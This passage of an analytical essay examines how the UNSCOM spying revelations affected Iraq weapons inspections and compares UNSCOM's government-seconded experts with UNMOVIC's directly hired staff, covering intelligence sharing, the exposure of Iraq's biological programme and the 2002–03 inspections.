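Iraq's complaint at first strengthened the Council's support for UNSCOM, whereas the critics' argument implies that it should have weakened it. On 23 October 1997, six days before Aziz's letter, five members, including China, France and Russia, had abstained on a resolution that threatened a travel ban on Iraqi officials. The British ambassador accused some colleagues of thinking that "oil runs thicker than blood". On 12 November, while Iraq was insisting that the Americans leave, all fifteen members voted to impose the ban. Even Yevgeny Primakov, the Russian foreign minister, had called Iraq's decision "very, very serious".

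The unity did not last. Russia and China criticised Butler for withdrawing the inspectors without consulting the Council. Sergei Lavrov, Russia's ambassador, asked what arrangement allowed American warplanes to escort the U-2 on its flights for UNSCOM. Three weeks after Aziz's letter, the Russian commissioner proposed having five deputy chairmen, which closely resembled Aziz's request for the other permanent members to share the leading posts. Russia did not accept the ban on Americans, but agreed with Iraq that the United States had too much control.

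Russia and France also had objections unrelated to who paid the inspectors. By the autumn of 1997, according to Crossette, they doubted that inspectors had much more to learn and wanted long-term monitoring and an end to sanctions. Changing the inspectors' contracts would not have settled those objections. Borrowed staff gave critics on the Council a good argument, but they had wanted a change of policy before the spying reports appeared. UNMOVIC's staff put the unity of the permanent members first in their list of lessons, and wrote that the inspected country would exploit any division among them.

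### What ended UNSCOM

Vest and Madsen wrote that the revelations were "what ultimately killed UNSCOM". If they meant that the scandal ended the inspections, the dates contradict them. Iraq had broken off cooperation months earlier, and the inspectors had left for good three weeks before the newspaper reports of 6 January 1999. By then UNSCOM had no prospect of sending any back soon.

Iraq had suspected the spying for years before anyone published it, and that suspicion may still have hardened its resistance when inspectors approached security sites. But those sites also housed the units that hid weapons and documents, so Iraq would have had reason to resist there even if every inspector had worked only for the UN. It had also hidden weapons and lied about its programmes since 1991, long before Shake the Tree began.

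The disclosures had more effect on UNSCOM's chances of returning to Iraq. Officials and diplomats told Crossette that the reports were reducing any chance that the inspection system would survive. According to the Inter Press Service, the disclosures also made it impossible for the United States and Britain to press for a return to the arrangements of 1998. Arms Control Today wrote that they might have fatally undermined UNSCOM's credibility. On 4 February Butler announced that he would not seek another term. A retired CIA officer told Vest and Madsen he hoped the results of the eavesdropping were "worth losing the only access" that outside disarmament experts had to Iraq.

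Yet several of these changes had begun before 6 January. Some Council members were already attacking Butler. After the December strikes, Iraq had said that UNSCOM could return only with a new leader and structure, and only after sanctions had ended. The Clinton administration was wavering too. It had insisted that only UNSCOM could judge Iraq's compliance, but a senior American policymaker who spoke to Gellman before his article appeared defended UNSCOM's record and said only that "some kind of an entity" had to verify compliance.

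Iraq kept UNMOVIC out for almost three years even though the UN employed its staff, and relented only when the United States was threatening war. This is the best evidence that Iraq's refusal did not depend on how the commission hired its inspectors. The scandal probably made it impossible to revive UNSCOM under its old name and staffing, and it gave governments a respectable reason to replace it. But the break itself came from the dispute over sanctions, Iraq's refusal to cooperate and the decision to bomb.

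### Other arms treaties

The UN's most senior officials predicted that other treaties would suffer. John Ruggie, an assistant secretary-general, told Gellman that the allegations, if true, would pose a serious challenge to "multilateral arms control efforts generally". Annan's spokesman, Fred Eckhard, said that they would damage UN disarmament work worldwide. Springer reported in March that Annan, Butler and Ekéus all feared the charges would make it harder to verify future agreements. Butler and Ekéus's agreement is significant because they had more reason than anyone to play the affair down.

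US officials defended the spying by pointing to circumstances peculiar to Iraq, namely the Council's requests for intelligence help and Iraq's concealment. "The whole purpose of UNSCOM was to spy on Iraq," a White House aide told TIME. By this reasoning, an operation in a defeated country that was hiding weapons from the Council set no precedent for inspections elsewhere. UNMOVIC's staff, who had no reason to excuse the spying, also called the Iraqi inspections unique. They noted that the inspections had followed a war, and thought the power to go anywhere at any time was unlikely to be a model for other inspectorates.

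That point about legal powers is reasonable, but it does less to restore trust. Governments deciding whether to admit foreign experts may remember what happened in Iraq even if their own treaty gives inspectors much weaker powers. They may also find it easier to refuse, because most treaty inspections depend on cooperation and are not backed by the threat of force. American officials reportedly weighed this danger, which came mostly from possible damage outside Iraq, before they hid antennas in UNSCOM's relay stations.

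It is harder to establish how much damage followed. Ruggie and Eckhard spoke conditionally, days after the bombing crisis, and neither named a treaty or a government that had turned inspectors away because of UNSCOM. Libya later admitted its banned weapons programmes and invited inspectors in, and UNMOVIC's staff recorded that the work went ahead without incident. But Libya is an easy test, because it had already decided to disarm and wanted inspectors to confirm it.

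## The case for experts and intelligence lent by governments

UNSCOM's leaders accepted some of this criticism, but they argued that the commission could not have disarmed Iraq without help from governments. Iraq was hiding its weapons programmes, and few people knew how to build such weapons, most of whom worked for a government.

UNSCOM's results are the best support for their argument. Ekéus told his Yale-UN Oral History interviewer in February 1998 that the coalition's bombing in 1991 had hit none of Iraq's missiles, its main target, because Iraqi crews kept them moving on trucks among ordinary traffic. The bombers also missed the main biological weapons plant, because the coalition did not know about it. Inspectors later accounted for nearly all the missiles and destroyed the plant. At Al-Muthanna, Iraq's largest chemical weapons site, they built an incinerator to burn mustard agent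 and converted one of Iraq's own production units to destroy nerve agents. Duelfer gave UNSCOM an A-minus for its technical work and a B for the precedents it had tried to set. He was grading his own organisation, but he also criticised it freely in the same interview.

### Where the experts worked

Ekéus found chemical weapons experts easier to recruit than biological ones. Many countries ran laboratories for defence against chemical weapons, and he already knew most of the specialists because he had chaired the international negotiations to ban the weapons. Biological experts were "a very rare commodity", since most countries had given up their biological programmes or never had one. Six or seven countries supplied nearly all of these experts, who might serve on a couple of missions but could not keep going back and were hard to replace.

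For long-range missiles, Ekéus could turn only to the United States, Britain, France, Russia and Germany. Germany had specialists partly because the former East German army had owned Scuds. Only the five declared nuclear powers could offer experts in nuclear weapon design, and UNSCOM drew on four of them. China declined to lend missile experts. Ekéus thought this was because specialists who work together every day eventually compare how they do things at home. He also suspected that some governments would not lend biological experts because their own programmes were secret. Some of the Western dominance that Iraq complained about therefore came from other countries' decisions not to lend experts.

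Duelfer was impatient with the idea of barring intelligence service staff from UNSCOM. In his Yale-UN Oral History Project interview, he asked where else UNSCOM could have found missile experts, adding that "the Red Cross doesn't have these things". He also doubted that a ban would have satisfied Iraq. He recalled that the IAEA said it tried to keep intelligence officers out, but Iraqis still accused it of employing them.

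Jacobs described inspecting a large pharmaceutical plant, for which he needed specialists in plant design and drug formulation, translators, and someone who could search large numbers of computer files quickly. Governments chose the people, and some of the skills UNSCOM asked for, such as reading aerial photographs, were common in intelligence services. As chief inspector, Jacobs never pressed team members to say where they worked. Those who preferred not to say were usually the technical, translation and logistics staff. His account makes the presence of intelligence officers look like an ordinary result of the need for skills, but it also shows that a chief inspector might not know who employed his team.

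Governments could also supply people and information quickly. Ekéus hurried to start because he reckoned the embargo was costing Iraq about $30 million a day. According to Duelfer, UNSCOM had no maps at first, and the United States provided them. In July 1991 Washington told UNSCOM that satellite pictures appeared to show undeclared Scuds at a military base. Tucker writes that a team was on its way to Iraq within 48 hours. The missiles turned out to be decoys, which the inspectors destroyed so that they would not confuse later counts from the air.

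UNSCOM needed people from governments because experts were scarce, but those governments had to keep paying them mostly because UNSCOM lacked money and time in 1991. Duelfer also preferred secondment because lent staff were easier to dismiss. If an inspector misused information, UNSCOM could telephone his government and send him home within two days. A UN employee could appeal, and UNSCOM's only usable evidence might be the word of an Iraqi defector in another country. When Duelfer became convinced that Iraq was paying someone on the UN payroll, he concluded that UNSCOM could do little more in such cases than keep the person away from sensitive work.

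That argument is good when the inspector is secretly working for Iraq, but much weaker when he is secretly working for the government that lent him, because UNSCOM would be asking that government to punish someone for following its orders. The lending government could also recall staff for its own purposes. By Gellman's account, UNSCOM's American director of operations clashed with the designer of the camera relays, and Washington recalled the director.

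### What UNSCOM and governments told each other

Because Iraq's declarations were false, the inspectors needed other leads. Ekéus estimated that Iraq had at first declared about a quarter of its missile programme and none of its biological or nuclear weapons work. For chemical weapons he said 60 per cent at one point in the interview and 75 per cent at another, so his figures are rough.

When he took the job, he wrote to many governments asking for everything they knew about Iraq's banned weapons. Only the United States answered the first round. Others followed once they saw that UNSCOM could keep a secret. Much of what governments sent was slanted, he said, because they wanted to steer UNSCOM. His analysts had to compare it with what the inspectors had seen.

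Some tips were extremely valuable. In 1991 defectors told UNSCOM where in central Baghdad to look for the nuclear weapons documents that led to the car park standoff. Ekéus and Blix both hesitated because they feared for the inspectors' safety, but Ekéus sent the team in. In February 1995 Duelfer and two colleagues went to northern Iraq to interview Wafiq al-Samarrai, who had headed Iraqi military intelligence during the war with Iran. Duelfer had pressed Washington hard to arrange the interview. Samarrai told them about the nerve agent VX and the kinds of documents Iraq had written on its remaining weapons. UNSCOM could question him better than a government could because its inspectors knew the factories.

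UNSCOM also gave governments information. When it told a government what it had learned about one of that country's companies, it asked to interview the company's managers. Immigration services asked Duelfer whether asylum seekers who claimed to have worked on Iraqi weapons were telling the truth. He could test them by asking what a particular factory looked like or who else worked there, and some of them became useful sources. In November 1995 Jordan used information from UNSCOM to intercept guidance systems for long-range missiles on their way to Iraq. In his 2000 Yale-UN Oral History interview, Ekéus said that similar systems had reached Iraq, that the Iraqis threw them into the Tigris, and that UNSCOM had to train divers to recover them.

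These exchanges are the best reason to let an inspectorate share information with governments. In each case UNSCOM chose what specific information to give and got help with disarmament in return. None required individual inspectors to report to their own governments. A strict version of the one-way rule would make such exchanges difficult, and Jordan might not have stopped the shipment without the tip.

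The claim that only governments could supply the necessary information was truer in 1991 than later. Duelfer thought that by 1995 UNSCOM was "way ahead" of the United States and every other government in overall knowledge of Iraq's programmes. Governments still sent useful fragments, but often only UNSCOM's analysts could see what they meant. Ekéus compared such a fragment to a single piece of a jigsaw when the commission had the rest of the puzzle. Governments remained important for work UNSCOM could not easily do itself, such as aerial photography and advanced laboratory tests. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, Finland, Norway and Sweden analysed UNSCOM's chemical samples.

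The Clinton administration argued that the Council's resolutions had called on governments to help UNSCOM with intelligence. Duelfer said that some Council members wanted proof of Iraqi deception, such as a hidden Scud, although the Council had originally made Iraq responsible for showing that it had disarmed. UNSCOM started investigating how Iraq hid things partly to meet that demand. Duelfer later wondered whether UNSCOM should have told the Council that Iraq's declarations were wrong and left the Council to deal with it. If so, some of the secret collection was done to meet a demand that UNSCOM could have refused.

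### How UNSCOM exposed the biological programme

Iraq's biological weapons programme shows most clearly what lent experts and lent intelligence each contributed, because Iraq denied the programme completely. Before the Gulf War the United States correctly believed that Iraq had anthrax and botulinum toxin, and it vaccinated its troops, but this belief did not lead inspectors to the main factory.

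Iraq also destroyed evidence. Two weeks before the first biological inspection in August 1991, it demolished buildings at the Salman Pak laboratory that had held fermenters and a chamber for testing aerosols. It crushed the chamber, bulldozed the site and covered it with fresh soil. It declared that only ten scientists had worked on a defensive programme. UNSCOM noticed that Iraq's list included senior officials and technical staff but no middle managers, and eventually established that more than 150 scientists and senior technicians had taken part.

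Al-Hakam, in the desert about 80 kilometres from Baghdad, was supposed to make chicken feed and a bacterial pesticide. It had watchtowers and a double fence, a feature UNSCOM's photo analysts looked for, and its animal cages seemed big enough for monkeys. When Ekéus asked for drawings of the building, Iraq provided those of the walls, floor and ceiling but claimed to have lost those of the ventilation, which is highly specialised in a plant that handles dangerous organisms. UNSCOM also learned that Iraq had imported expensive high-efficiency air filters, which Iraqi officials said farmers needed because of the smell of cows.

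The experts' training could also mislead them. Many inspectors assumed that Iraq would protect its workers, so they concluded that nobody could have made biological weapons at Al-Hakam, which lacked the safety barriers a Western plant would have needed. Other details suggested that somebody could have. For example, the plant's spray drier could produce particles too fine to settle on crops, as a pesticide should, but the right size to hang in the air and reach deep into people's lungs.

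The breakthrough came from purchases of growth medium, the nutrient mixture used to grow bacteria. In 1994 UNSCOM was setting up long-term monitoring and had to work out what each biological site did. It took on full-time biologists, probably on loan like the other weapons experts at headquarters. UNSCOM learned from suppliers that Iraq had imported nearly 39 tons of medium in 1988 alone. UNSCOM could account for only 22 tons.

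Some accounts credit Israel with providing the import records. This is plausible, because Israeli experts had been meeting UNSCOM's specialists since March 1994, and Ekéus (2023) devoted a chapter of *Iraq Disarmed* to working with Israel. But Duelfer mentioned only data from suppliers and data found in Iraq, and Tucker credits the suppliers.

Iraqi officials told UNSCOM that uneducated clerks had kept increasing the orders because there was plenty of money. They also said the missing 17 tons had gone to four regional clinics, all of which had burned down in riots after the war. UNSCOM's specialists found three problems with this story:

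- All of Iraq's hospitals together used less than 200 kilograms of medium a year for diagnosis, so 17 tons would have lasted them more than 85 years.
- Most of the medium was not of the types that hospitals normally use, but it was suitable for growing anthrax.
- Medium spoils soon after someone opens the package, so hospitals buy it in packs of up to a kilogram. Iraq had bought drums of 25 to 100 kilograms.

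UNSCOM reported the discrepancy to the Council in April 1995. Duelfer recalled that Aziz then offered Ekéus a bargain in which Iraq would satisfy UNSCOM on biology if its June report was positive about chemical weapons and missiles. Ekéus wrote a report that was positive enough for Iraq, over the objections of Duelfer and others, and on 1 July Iraq made its partial admission. It conceded more after Hussein Kamel defected, and later confessed to making thousands of litres of anthrax spores and botulinum toxin at al-Hakam. UNSCOM destroyed the plant with explosives in June 1996.

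The lent specialists knew which medium hospitals use and how fine a pesticide should be, so they could show that Iraq's explanations were false. They learned from outside information how much medium Iraq had bought, which they could not have worked out by looking at a factory. According to Duelfer and Tucker, the decisive figures came from companies rather than spies, although UNSCOM usually needed governments' help to reach the companies. Iraq confessed because it wanted the oil embargo lifted and, later, because it feared what Kamel would reveal; neither the experts nor the figures forced it to. The case also shows the risk of relying on lent staff, because UNSCOM had gone three years without asking for a full-time biologist.

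### The decline after the early years

UNMOVIC's staff concluded that governments had offered their best people mainly in the early years. The biological investigation partly contradicts this, since its most important work took place in 1994 and 1995. Ekéus also described an inspection in the autumn of 1996 led by a Dutch colonel who had spent his career in laboratories. The colonel and a team of structural engineers spent days digging into a bunker at Al-Muthanna that had partly collapsed in the bombing, and recovered a safe containing reports on the production of VX. By Ekéus's account, Iraq had until then admitted making only 25 grams, and the papers proved that it had made about 4,000 kilograms. These successes show that governments still sent some excellent people, but UNSCOM's leaders chose which successes to describe, so they are weak evidence about the average inspector.

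Critics also point out that inspectors found much less after 1995. Tucker dated the decline even earlier, to after 1992, when surprise inspections repeatedly found nothing at sites where national intelligence agencies suspected weapons were hidden. He blamed this partly on Iraqi agents, who bugged hotel rooms, tapped telephones and infiltrated UNSCOM's Baghdad office. Tim Trevan, UNSCOM's political adviser and spokesman from 1992 to 1995, wrote in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn before inspections resumed in 2002 that UNSCOM had used up its good intelligence, fewer defectors were coming forward and the Iraqis were "hiding things better".

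A simpler explanation is that there was little left to find. Duelfer, who led the American search for weapons after the invasion, partly accepted this. In *Some long-term effects of UNSCOM* (2021), he wrote that UNSCOM had been right to call Iraq's chemical declarations incomplete, but that the errors could be considered militarily insignificant. Old chemical shells kept turning up, left over from the more than 100,000 Iraq made in the 1980s.

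Ekéus later told UNA-UK, a British charity that supports the UN, that by 1998 "we were certain" that Iraq's banned weapons capabilities were gone. According to Responsible Statecraft (2023), his memoir also says there was considerable evidence when he left UNSCOM that the situation was largely under control. But in his February 1998 interview he was still worried about missing VX and thought Iraq was probably moving chemical weapons materials around on trucks, so he seems to have become more certain with hindsight.

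This partly clears the lent experts, who could not find weapons that no longer existed. But it weakens the case for the later secret operations, because UNSCOM relied on foreign intelligence services to decode Iraqi radio messages when there was least left to discover and when working with those services did the most political damage.

### Useful by-products and covert spying

In January 1999 American officials described the intelligence they had received as a by-product of the inspectors' work, according to Lippman and Goshko. Critics saw it as a windfall that the United States could use against Saddam Hussein. The officials' description is fair for much of the information. An analyst who studies a photograph for UNSCOM cannot forget it when he returns to his government, and Duelfer thought any commission asking for help had to accept this. The inspectors were also legitimately useful to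 governments. Ekéus told UNA-UK that after the inspectors left, governments had to rely on their own "meagre" intelligence about Iraq.

Duelfer was puzzled that the United States helped UNSCOM so much, because Washington presumably did not want it to report that Iraq had disarmed, which would have opened the way to ending the oil embargo. Ekéus encouraged Iraq to cooperate by arguing that a positive report would put Washington in a difficult position. The United States may have helped partly because of what it was learning about Iraq, though Duelfer did not suggest this. If so, a government that lends people does not necessarily share the inspectors' aims.

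Ekéus and Butler defended help from governments only when UNSCOM had asked for it and used it for disarmament under the chairman's control. Both condemned the hidden antennas, if the story was true. Ekéus also thought that such an operation would have gained little, because an intercepted signal means nothing without context. Shake the Tree met their conditions at first, but less well once the NSA controlled the results.

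Someone can therefore consistently defend lent experts and condemn covert spying. But the chairman could control only what he knew about, and he reportedly did not know about the antennas. On the general problem, Duelfer said that UNSCOM tried to limit what lent experts did and could see, and that "no system is perfect".

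## Did direct hiring cost UNMOVIC skill or intelligence?

Critics predicted that a commission that hired its own staff would have weaker inspectors and, because it gave intelligence services nothing in return, would receive fewer secrets from them. Ekéus and Duelfer said that the best experts worked for governments, and Squassoni reported the critics' argument that highly qualified people would not give up seniority and benefits at home for a short UN job. The best test of these predictions is the sixteen weeks that UNMOVIC spent in Iraq, from 27 November 2002 to 18 March 2003.

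### What the inspectors did and found

UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, including 88 that no inspector had visited before. It averaged more than six inspections a day, at palaces, Republican Guard bases, government buildings, farms and private homes. Higher totals include the work of the IAEA, which made 237 inspections at 148 sites, according to Arms Control Today's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* (2003). Together they made 968 inspections at up to 559 sites, or somewhat fewer if they visited some of the same places. Squassoni's combined figure of 750 inspections at 550 sites is therefore about right for sites but too low for inspections. Her edition of 13 March 2003 gave that figure before the inspections ended, and her October edition repeated it.

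UNMOVIC (2003) told the Council at the end of February that it had made every visit without notice and had seen no convincing evidence that Iraq knew of any in advance. UNSCOM, by contrast, had suffered leaks and tip-offs.

The inspectors' most important discovery concerned the Al Samoud 2, a missile that Iraq had declared. Missile experts concluded unanimously that both versions could fly further than the permitted 150 kilometres, and Blix ordered Iraq to destroy them. Arms Control Today used his May 2003 report to list what the inspectors saw destroyed and what remained when they left.

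| Item | Destroyed | Left intact |
|---|---|---|
| Al Samoud 2 missiles | 72 | 25 |
| Launchers for the missiles | 3 | 6 |
| Engines for the missiles | 5 | 326 |
| Chambers for casting banned missile motors | 2 | None reported |
| Shells filled with mustard gas, which UNSCOM had found in 1997 | 14 | None reported |
| Banned chemical equipment that Iraq had reinstalled | 0 | 8 pieces |

Other accounts give different numbers of missiles. Blix (2003), in *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council*, said that Iraq had destroyed 50 of the 75 missiles it had deployed, while the United Nations' *UN Inspectors Found No Evidence of Prohibited Weapons Programmes* (2003) put the total at about 70. The figures agree if Iraq had not yet deployed the other 22 missiles.

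The inspectors' other finds were minor. They included 14 empty rocket warheads designed for chemical agent, part of a cluster munition, fuel tanks that Iraq might have modified for spraying agents, and at most a litre of a chemical used to make mustard gas. Inspectors also watched Iraq dig for 157 biological bombs it claimed to have destroyed in 1991. The remains accounted for 104 of them, and UNSCOM had earlier found 24 at the same site. Liquid from two of the bombs tested positive for anthrax. The excavation supported Iraq's account of the bombs but could not show how much anthrax Iraq had made.

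In his last briefing, on 5 June 2003, Blix told the Council that, apart from the Al Samoud 2 missile, UNMOVIC had found no evidence that Iraq had continued or resumed its weapons programmes. He added that a long list of items remained unaccounted for, but that it was "not justified to jump to the conclusion" that they existed.

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team with free access to the country, found no trace of weapons stockpiles, as Associated Press' *Inquiry says British Iraq intelligence "seriously flawed"* reported in July 2004. In its final report that autumn, under Duelfer, the group judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and found no credible sign that it had made more. Blix's caution was therefore much better justified than the confident claims of governments that employed far more weapons experts.

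UNMOVIC did miss some things. Kay, who led the Iraq Survey Group before Duelfer, told Congress in October 2003 that Iraq had hidden equipment and research from the inspectors, including laboratories run by its intelligence service and designs for longer-range missiles. UNMOVIC (2003) replied that most of his findings concerned subjects it already knew about, but it was defending its own work and had not seen his full report. Kay's team had found much less than Washington had expected, and what UNMOVIC missed was research and equipment rather than usable weapons.

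### A shortage of experienced staff

About a third of UNSCOM's experienced staff had stayed on at UNMOVIC, and by November 2002 UNMOVIC had 267 trained people on its roster. It therefore had enough inspectors to start work, but it lacked people who already knew the Iraqi programmes and could lead a team or judge its findings.

UNMOVIC later described how this shortage disrupted its plan to rotate staff between field operations and analysis, which it had separated. The rotation was meant to teach analysts about the sites and inspectors about how headquarters used their reports. But teams were inspecting several sites a day while Blix also needed detailed reports for the Council, and the rotation turned into a "tug of war" over the few people who could do either job well. UNMOVIC thought the problem might have eased as people on the roster gained experience.

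UNMOVIC's own rules probably made the shortage worse. Only headquarters staff could serve as chief inspectors, so every mission took an experienced person away from the New York office. UNSCOM could put outsiders in charge, but its small headquarters staff had been overstretched too, so UN contracts were not the only cause of the shortage.

The training requirement also slowed any attempt to add people quickly. On 1 November 2002 a Pentagon official, Bill Luti, passed on drafts by the staff of the National Security Council, the president's advisory body on foreign and defence policy. One paper in *NSC Papers on Providing Support to UNMOVIC* (Luti 2002) lists a need for about 25 inspectors in each of the chemical, biological, nuclear and missile fields. Under its plan, those in the fields UNMOVIC covered would first take UNMOVIC's course, which would next start on 27 January 2003. After a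 course of about a month, they would have been available at the end of February, less than three weeks before the inspectors left. UNSCOM could have had a borrowed expert in Iraq within days.

Even after the spying scandal, the first American idea for strengthening UNMOVIC was to lend it people. A draft letter to Blix in the same papers accepts his determination to keep the inspections under UN control, then suggests that Washington could supply more Americans through an existing arrangement for seconding military officers to the UN Secretariat.

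It is less clear whether UNMOVIC's inspectors were less skilled than UNSCOM's. Squassoni quoted a former UNSCOM staff member who ran UNMOVIC's training as saying that inspectors did not need to be experts in chemical or biological weapons: "You just need to be able to spot deviations from the norm." That may be enough for routine monitoring, but it probably would not have been enough to investigate Al-Hakam.

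UNMOVIC recorded some lapses in skill. Early UNSCOM teams included a professional photographer, but later UNSCOM teams and UNMOVIC relied on inspectors with little training in photography. Some of their pictures were out of focus or had no labels, and some video was almost unwatchable. Too few interpreters knew the technical vocabulary, and a second translator often read a document differently from the first. But these problems began under UNSCOM, so they are poor evidence against hiring on UN contracts.

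British defence intelligence staff judged that most visits in the first six weeks were meant to familiarise inspectors with the sites and inspection techniques, according to the Iraq Inquiry, a British public inquiry that reported in 2016. From early January the inspections became longer and more intrusive. At every site UNSCOM had known, UNMOVIC also had to work out again what each building was for and what it contained. New staff spent some of this time learning their job, but any inspectorate would have needed to catch up after four years away.

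On 7 March 2003 Blix told the Security Council that he would rather have "twice the amount of high quality information" about sites than twice the number of expert inspectors.

### What Washington and London passed on

The Iraq Inquiry found that Britain's foreign intelligence service gave UN inspectors about 170 reports between December 2000 and March 2003. Ministers said that Britain had passed on all the relevant intelligence it owned, but this did not cover intelligence that belonged to allies.

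About 30 pieces of British intelligence, from human sources and satellite pictures, concerned 19 sites. According to the Iraq Inquiry, UNMOVIC visited seven of them, examined part of another and searched one more with ground-penetrating radar, so inspectors never reached about half the sites. The defence intelligence staff wrote in February that inspectors had been to all but one of a group of sites identified by Britain, but was presumably counting a different group.

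Washington was slower to share intelligence. On 9 January 2003, about six weeks into the inspections, Secretary of State Colin Powell said that the United States had begun sharing significant intelligence a few days earlier but was still withholding sensitive information. On 11 February, CIA director George Tenet told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the agency had given the inspectors "every site that we have that is of high or moderate value".

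In January 2004 the CIA acknowledged to Senator Carl Levin that it had not told the UN about 21 of the 105 sites it ranked highest, though it had shared the other 84. The Senate Intelligence Committee's report on pre-war intelligence, published that July, concluded that officials had been wrong to claim in public that the CIA had shared everything on its high and moderate priority sites.

The leads produced very little. In January 2003, the Associated Press analysis *Inspectors have covered CIA's sites of 'concern'* found that inspectors had visited 13 sites that American and British agencies had publicly identified as major worries, and had reported no sign of revived weapons work. That June, Blix told the BBC that his teams had followed intelligence to a great many sites and found something at only three, none of it related to weapons of mass destruction. "That shook me a bit," he said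 in Penketh's *Blix* (2003), an article in the Independent. The governments had told him he would get their best intelligence, so he wondered what the rest was like.

One of the three was probably the home of an Iraqi scientist, where on 16 January 2003 inspectors found more than 2,000 pages about enriching uranium with lasers. Blix told the Council in February that intelligence had been valuable there. Iraq had not declared the papers, but they did not show that a weapons programme was still running.

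UNMOVIC also carried out inspections to check reports that Iraq was making biological weapons in trucks. Its teams looked for places where trucks could connect to water or power. They found no such trucks, and neither did the Iraq Survey Group.

The 21 sites that the CIA held back could not have led inspectors to stockpiles, since the Iraq Survey Group found none anywhere. But if inspectors had visited those sites and found nothing, the Council would have had more reason to doubt American intelligence before the war. Washington's six-week delay in sharing other leads also left less time for inspections to raise such doubts.

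### Why governments held back

The one-way rule may have put some governments off, as UNMOVIC's staff acknowledged, but it does not explain the timing well. Britain supplied reports under the rule for more than two years, and the Iraq Inquiry records that Blix told the Council in February 2003 that the flow of intelligence was increasing. Since the rule applied throughout, something else must have changed in January, and the most obvious change was that Washington wanted the inspectors to find something before it went to war.

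The IAEA's experience also suggests that the rule was not the main obstacle. UNMOVIC's rule did not apply to the agency, but the agency also complained that governments had not given it information it could act on. The supply grew towards the end but "remained limited", according to the Iraq Inquiry's summary of the agency's report.

The rule may still have made the intelligence worse. An agency that learns why a lead failed can correct or drop its source, but UNMOVIC could not routinely explain what its teams had seen. Governments got some feedback from Blix's public reports, and Iraqis escorted every team, so failed searches were hardly secret. It is harder to judge whether closer discussion would have exposed the bad sources sooner, because neither government seemed eager to learn that its intelligence was wrong.

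There is better evidence that Washington feared leaks. Powell said openly that he was withholding sensitive material. In April 2003 John Bolton, then the State Department's senior arms control official, discussed a future role for UNMOVIC with Tony Brenton, a British diplomat in Washington. Brenton reported that the Americans did not want the commission's inspectors to handle secrets about countries outside Iraq, such as the networks that bought and financed weapons technology. Even in the longer term, they would consider using UNMOVIC only if it was reformed. Brenton found the point about intelligence persuasive.

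The officials had political reasons to say this. The Bush administration had just gone to war despite Blix's request for more time, and it wanted its own teams to validate whatever they found. The worry also predated UN contracts, because Washington had restricted UNSCOM's access to satellite pictures when staff were seconded. Employing more people from more countries may have increased it.

Some of the difficulty came from weak intelligence. A British inquiry found that some of Britain's sources had been "seriously flawed" or unreliable, the Associated Press reported in July 2004. Weak intelligence is a better explanation for the many failed searches than either the rule or the fear of leaks. It does not explain why Washington held sites back, since Tenet spoke of his agency's intelligence as proven.

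Critics also complained that UN inspectors could not use defectors well, because they had little experience of debriefing them and no means of resettling them. No Iraqi weapons scientist is known to have defected while UNMOVIC was in the country. UNMOVIC asked to interview 54 scientists in private and was able to interview 14. The Security Council had given it the right to interview people abroad, but Blix was still preparing to use that right when the war began. He said that it was not the UN's role to entice defectors. Squassoni quotes Duelfer as saying that UNSCOM could have accounted for Iraq's weapons quickly if it could have offered 100 American residence permits. Only a government could have supplied those permits, and either commission could have asked for them without having seconded inspectors on its staff.

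### What else had changed since UNSCOM

UNMOVIC benefited from two years of preparation and commercial satellite pictures, but neither advantage depended on who paid its staff. Any inspectorate set up in 2000 could have had both.

The threat of war probably mattered more. In *A New Approach*, an August 2002 collection from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, Mathews (2002) argued that only a credible and continuing military threat would get inspectors into Iraq and let them do their job. Iraq admitted them that autumn as American forces gathered nearby. Squassoni thought Iraq might have cooperated on access in the hope of avoiding an attack. UNMOVIC's prompt entry is therefore weak evidence that Iraq trusted UN employees more than it had trusted borrowed staff.

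The same threat also worked against UNMOVIC, which had to follow as many leads as it could in sixteen weeks. It later said its inspections could have been more thorough with more time. U-2 and Mirage reconnaissance flights did not start until mid-February. UNSCOM took almost four years to expose the biological programme, so UNMOVIC's failure to settle the old questions in four months does not show that its staff were less able.

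Comparing what the two commissions found is also misleading because Iraq had few weapons left after 1993. Blix pointed out in his last briefing that by the end of that year UNSCOM had destroyed most of the weapons it ever found, and that Iraq had declared nearly all of these weapons or the sites where they were held. For many years afterward, neither commission made a significant find of weapons, even though UNSCOM still had its seconded experts and, from 1996, intercepted Iraqi radio traffic.

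The record contradicts the strongest predictions about UNMOVIC. It recruited enough trained people to work at a pace that UNSCOM rarely matched, and governments gave it a large amount of intelligence without receiving any in return. Its independence meant slower reinforcement and possibly some lost information. But UNMOVIC never faced the hardest task that UNSCOM's borrowed specialists had faced, proving that a government was lying about a large secret weapons programme. Iraq no longer had one, so the inspections of 2002 and 2003 did not test whether UNMOVIC's staff would have found it.

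## Would UN contracts have prevented the spying?

Critics of secondment expected direct hiring to stop governments from using inspectors as cover. In its written history, UNMOVIC recommended fixed-term contracts because people would see staff lent by governments as loyal first to those governments, but it did not argue that contracts would prevent spying.

### The UNSCOM channels under UNMOVIC's rules

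The table sets each way that governments reportedly learned about Iraq through UNSCOM against the UNMOVIC rule most likely to have stopped it.

| UNSCOM channel | UNMOVIC rule most likely to stop it | What would still have been possible |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors reporting home | Article 100 and confidentiality duties | Roster members talking after they returned to their usual jobs |
| Conversations at the Gateway office | Ban on chief inspectors dealing directly with governments | Informal contact |
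| U-2 photographs | None | The United States would still have flown the aircraft |
| Shake the Tree, portable scanners | Blix's refusal to eavesdrop, and the one-way rule | A later chairman changing the policy |
| Shake the Tree, automatic devices | Blix's refusal to eavesdrop, and the one-way rule | A later chairman agreeing to the devices |
| Antennas in camera relays | Buying equipment and employing the people who installed it | A technician secretly working for a government, or tampering before delivery |
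| MI6 and CIA officers on teams | None, if they hid their real employer | Governments putting such officers forward as candidates |

UNSCOM's inspectors had already promised not to take instructions from governments or pass on information, so Article 100 added little to their duties. The bigger change was that UNMOVIC's core staff had no government office to go back to after a mission. The chairman could also decline to renew the contract of anyone who fell short. A government could still question roster members once they were back in their usual jobs. Despite the legal obstacle, little prevented this in practice, because UNMOVIC had no way of knowing what its former inspectors said at home.

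An international contract did not prevent one of the earliest lapses. David Kay was on the IAEA's staff, not on loan from the US government, when his team reported to the State Department during the car park standoff of 1991. This was hardly espionage, but it suggests that inspectors under pressure may turn to the government most able to help them, whoever employs them.

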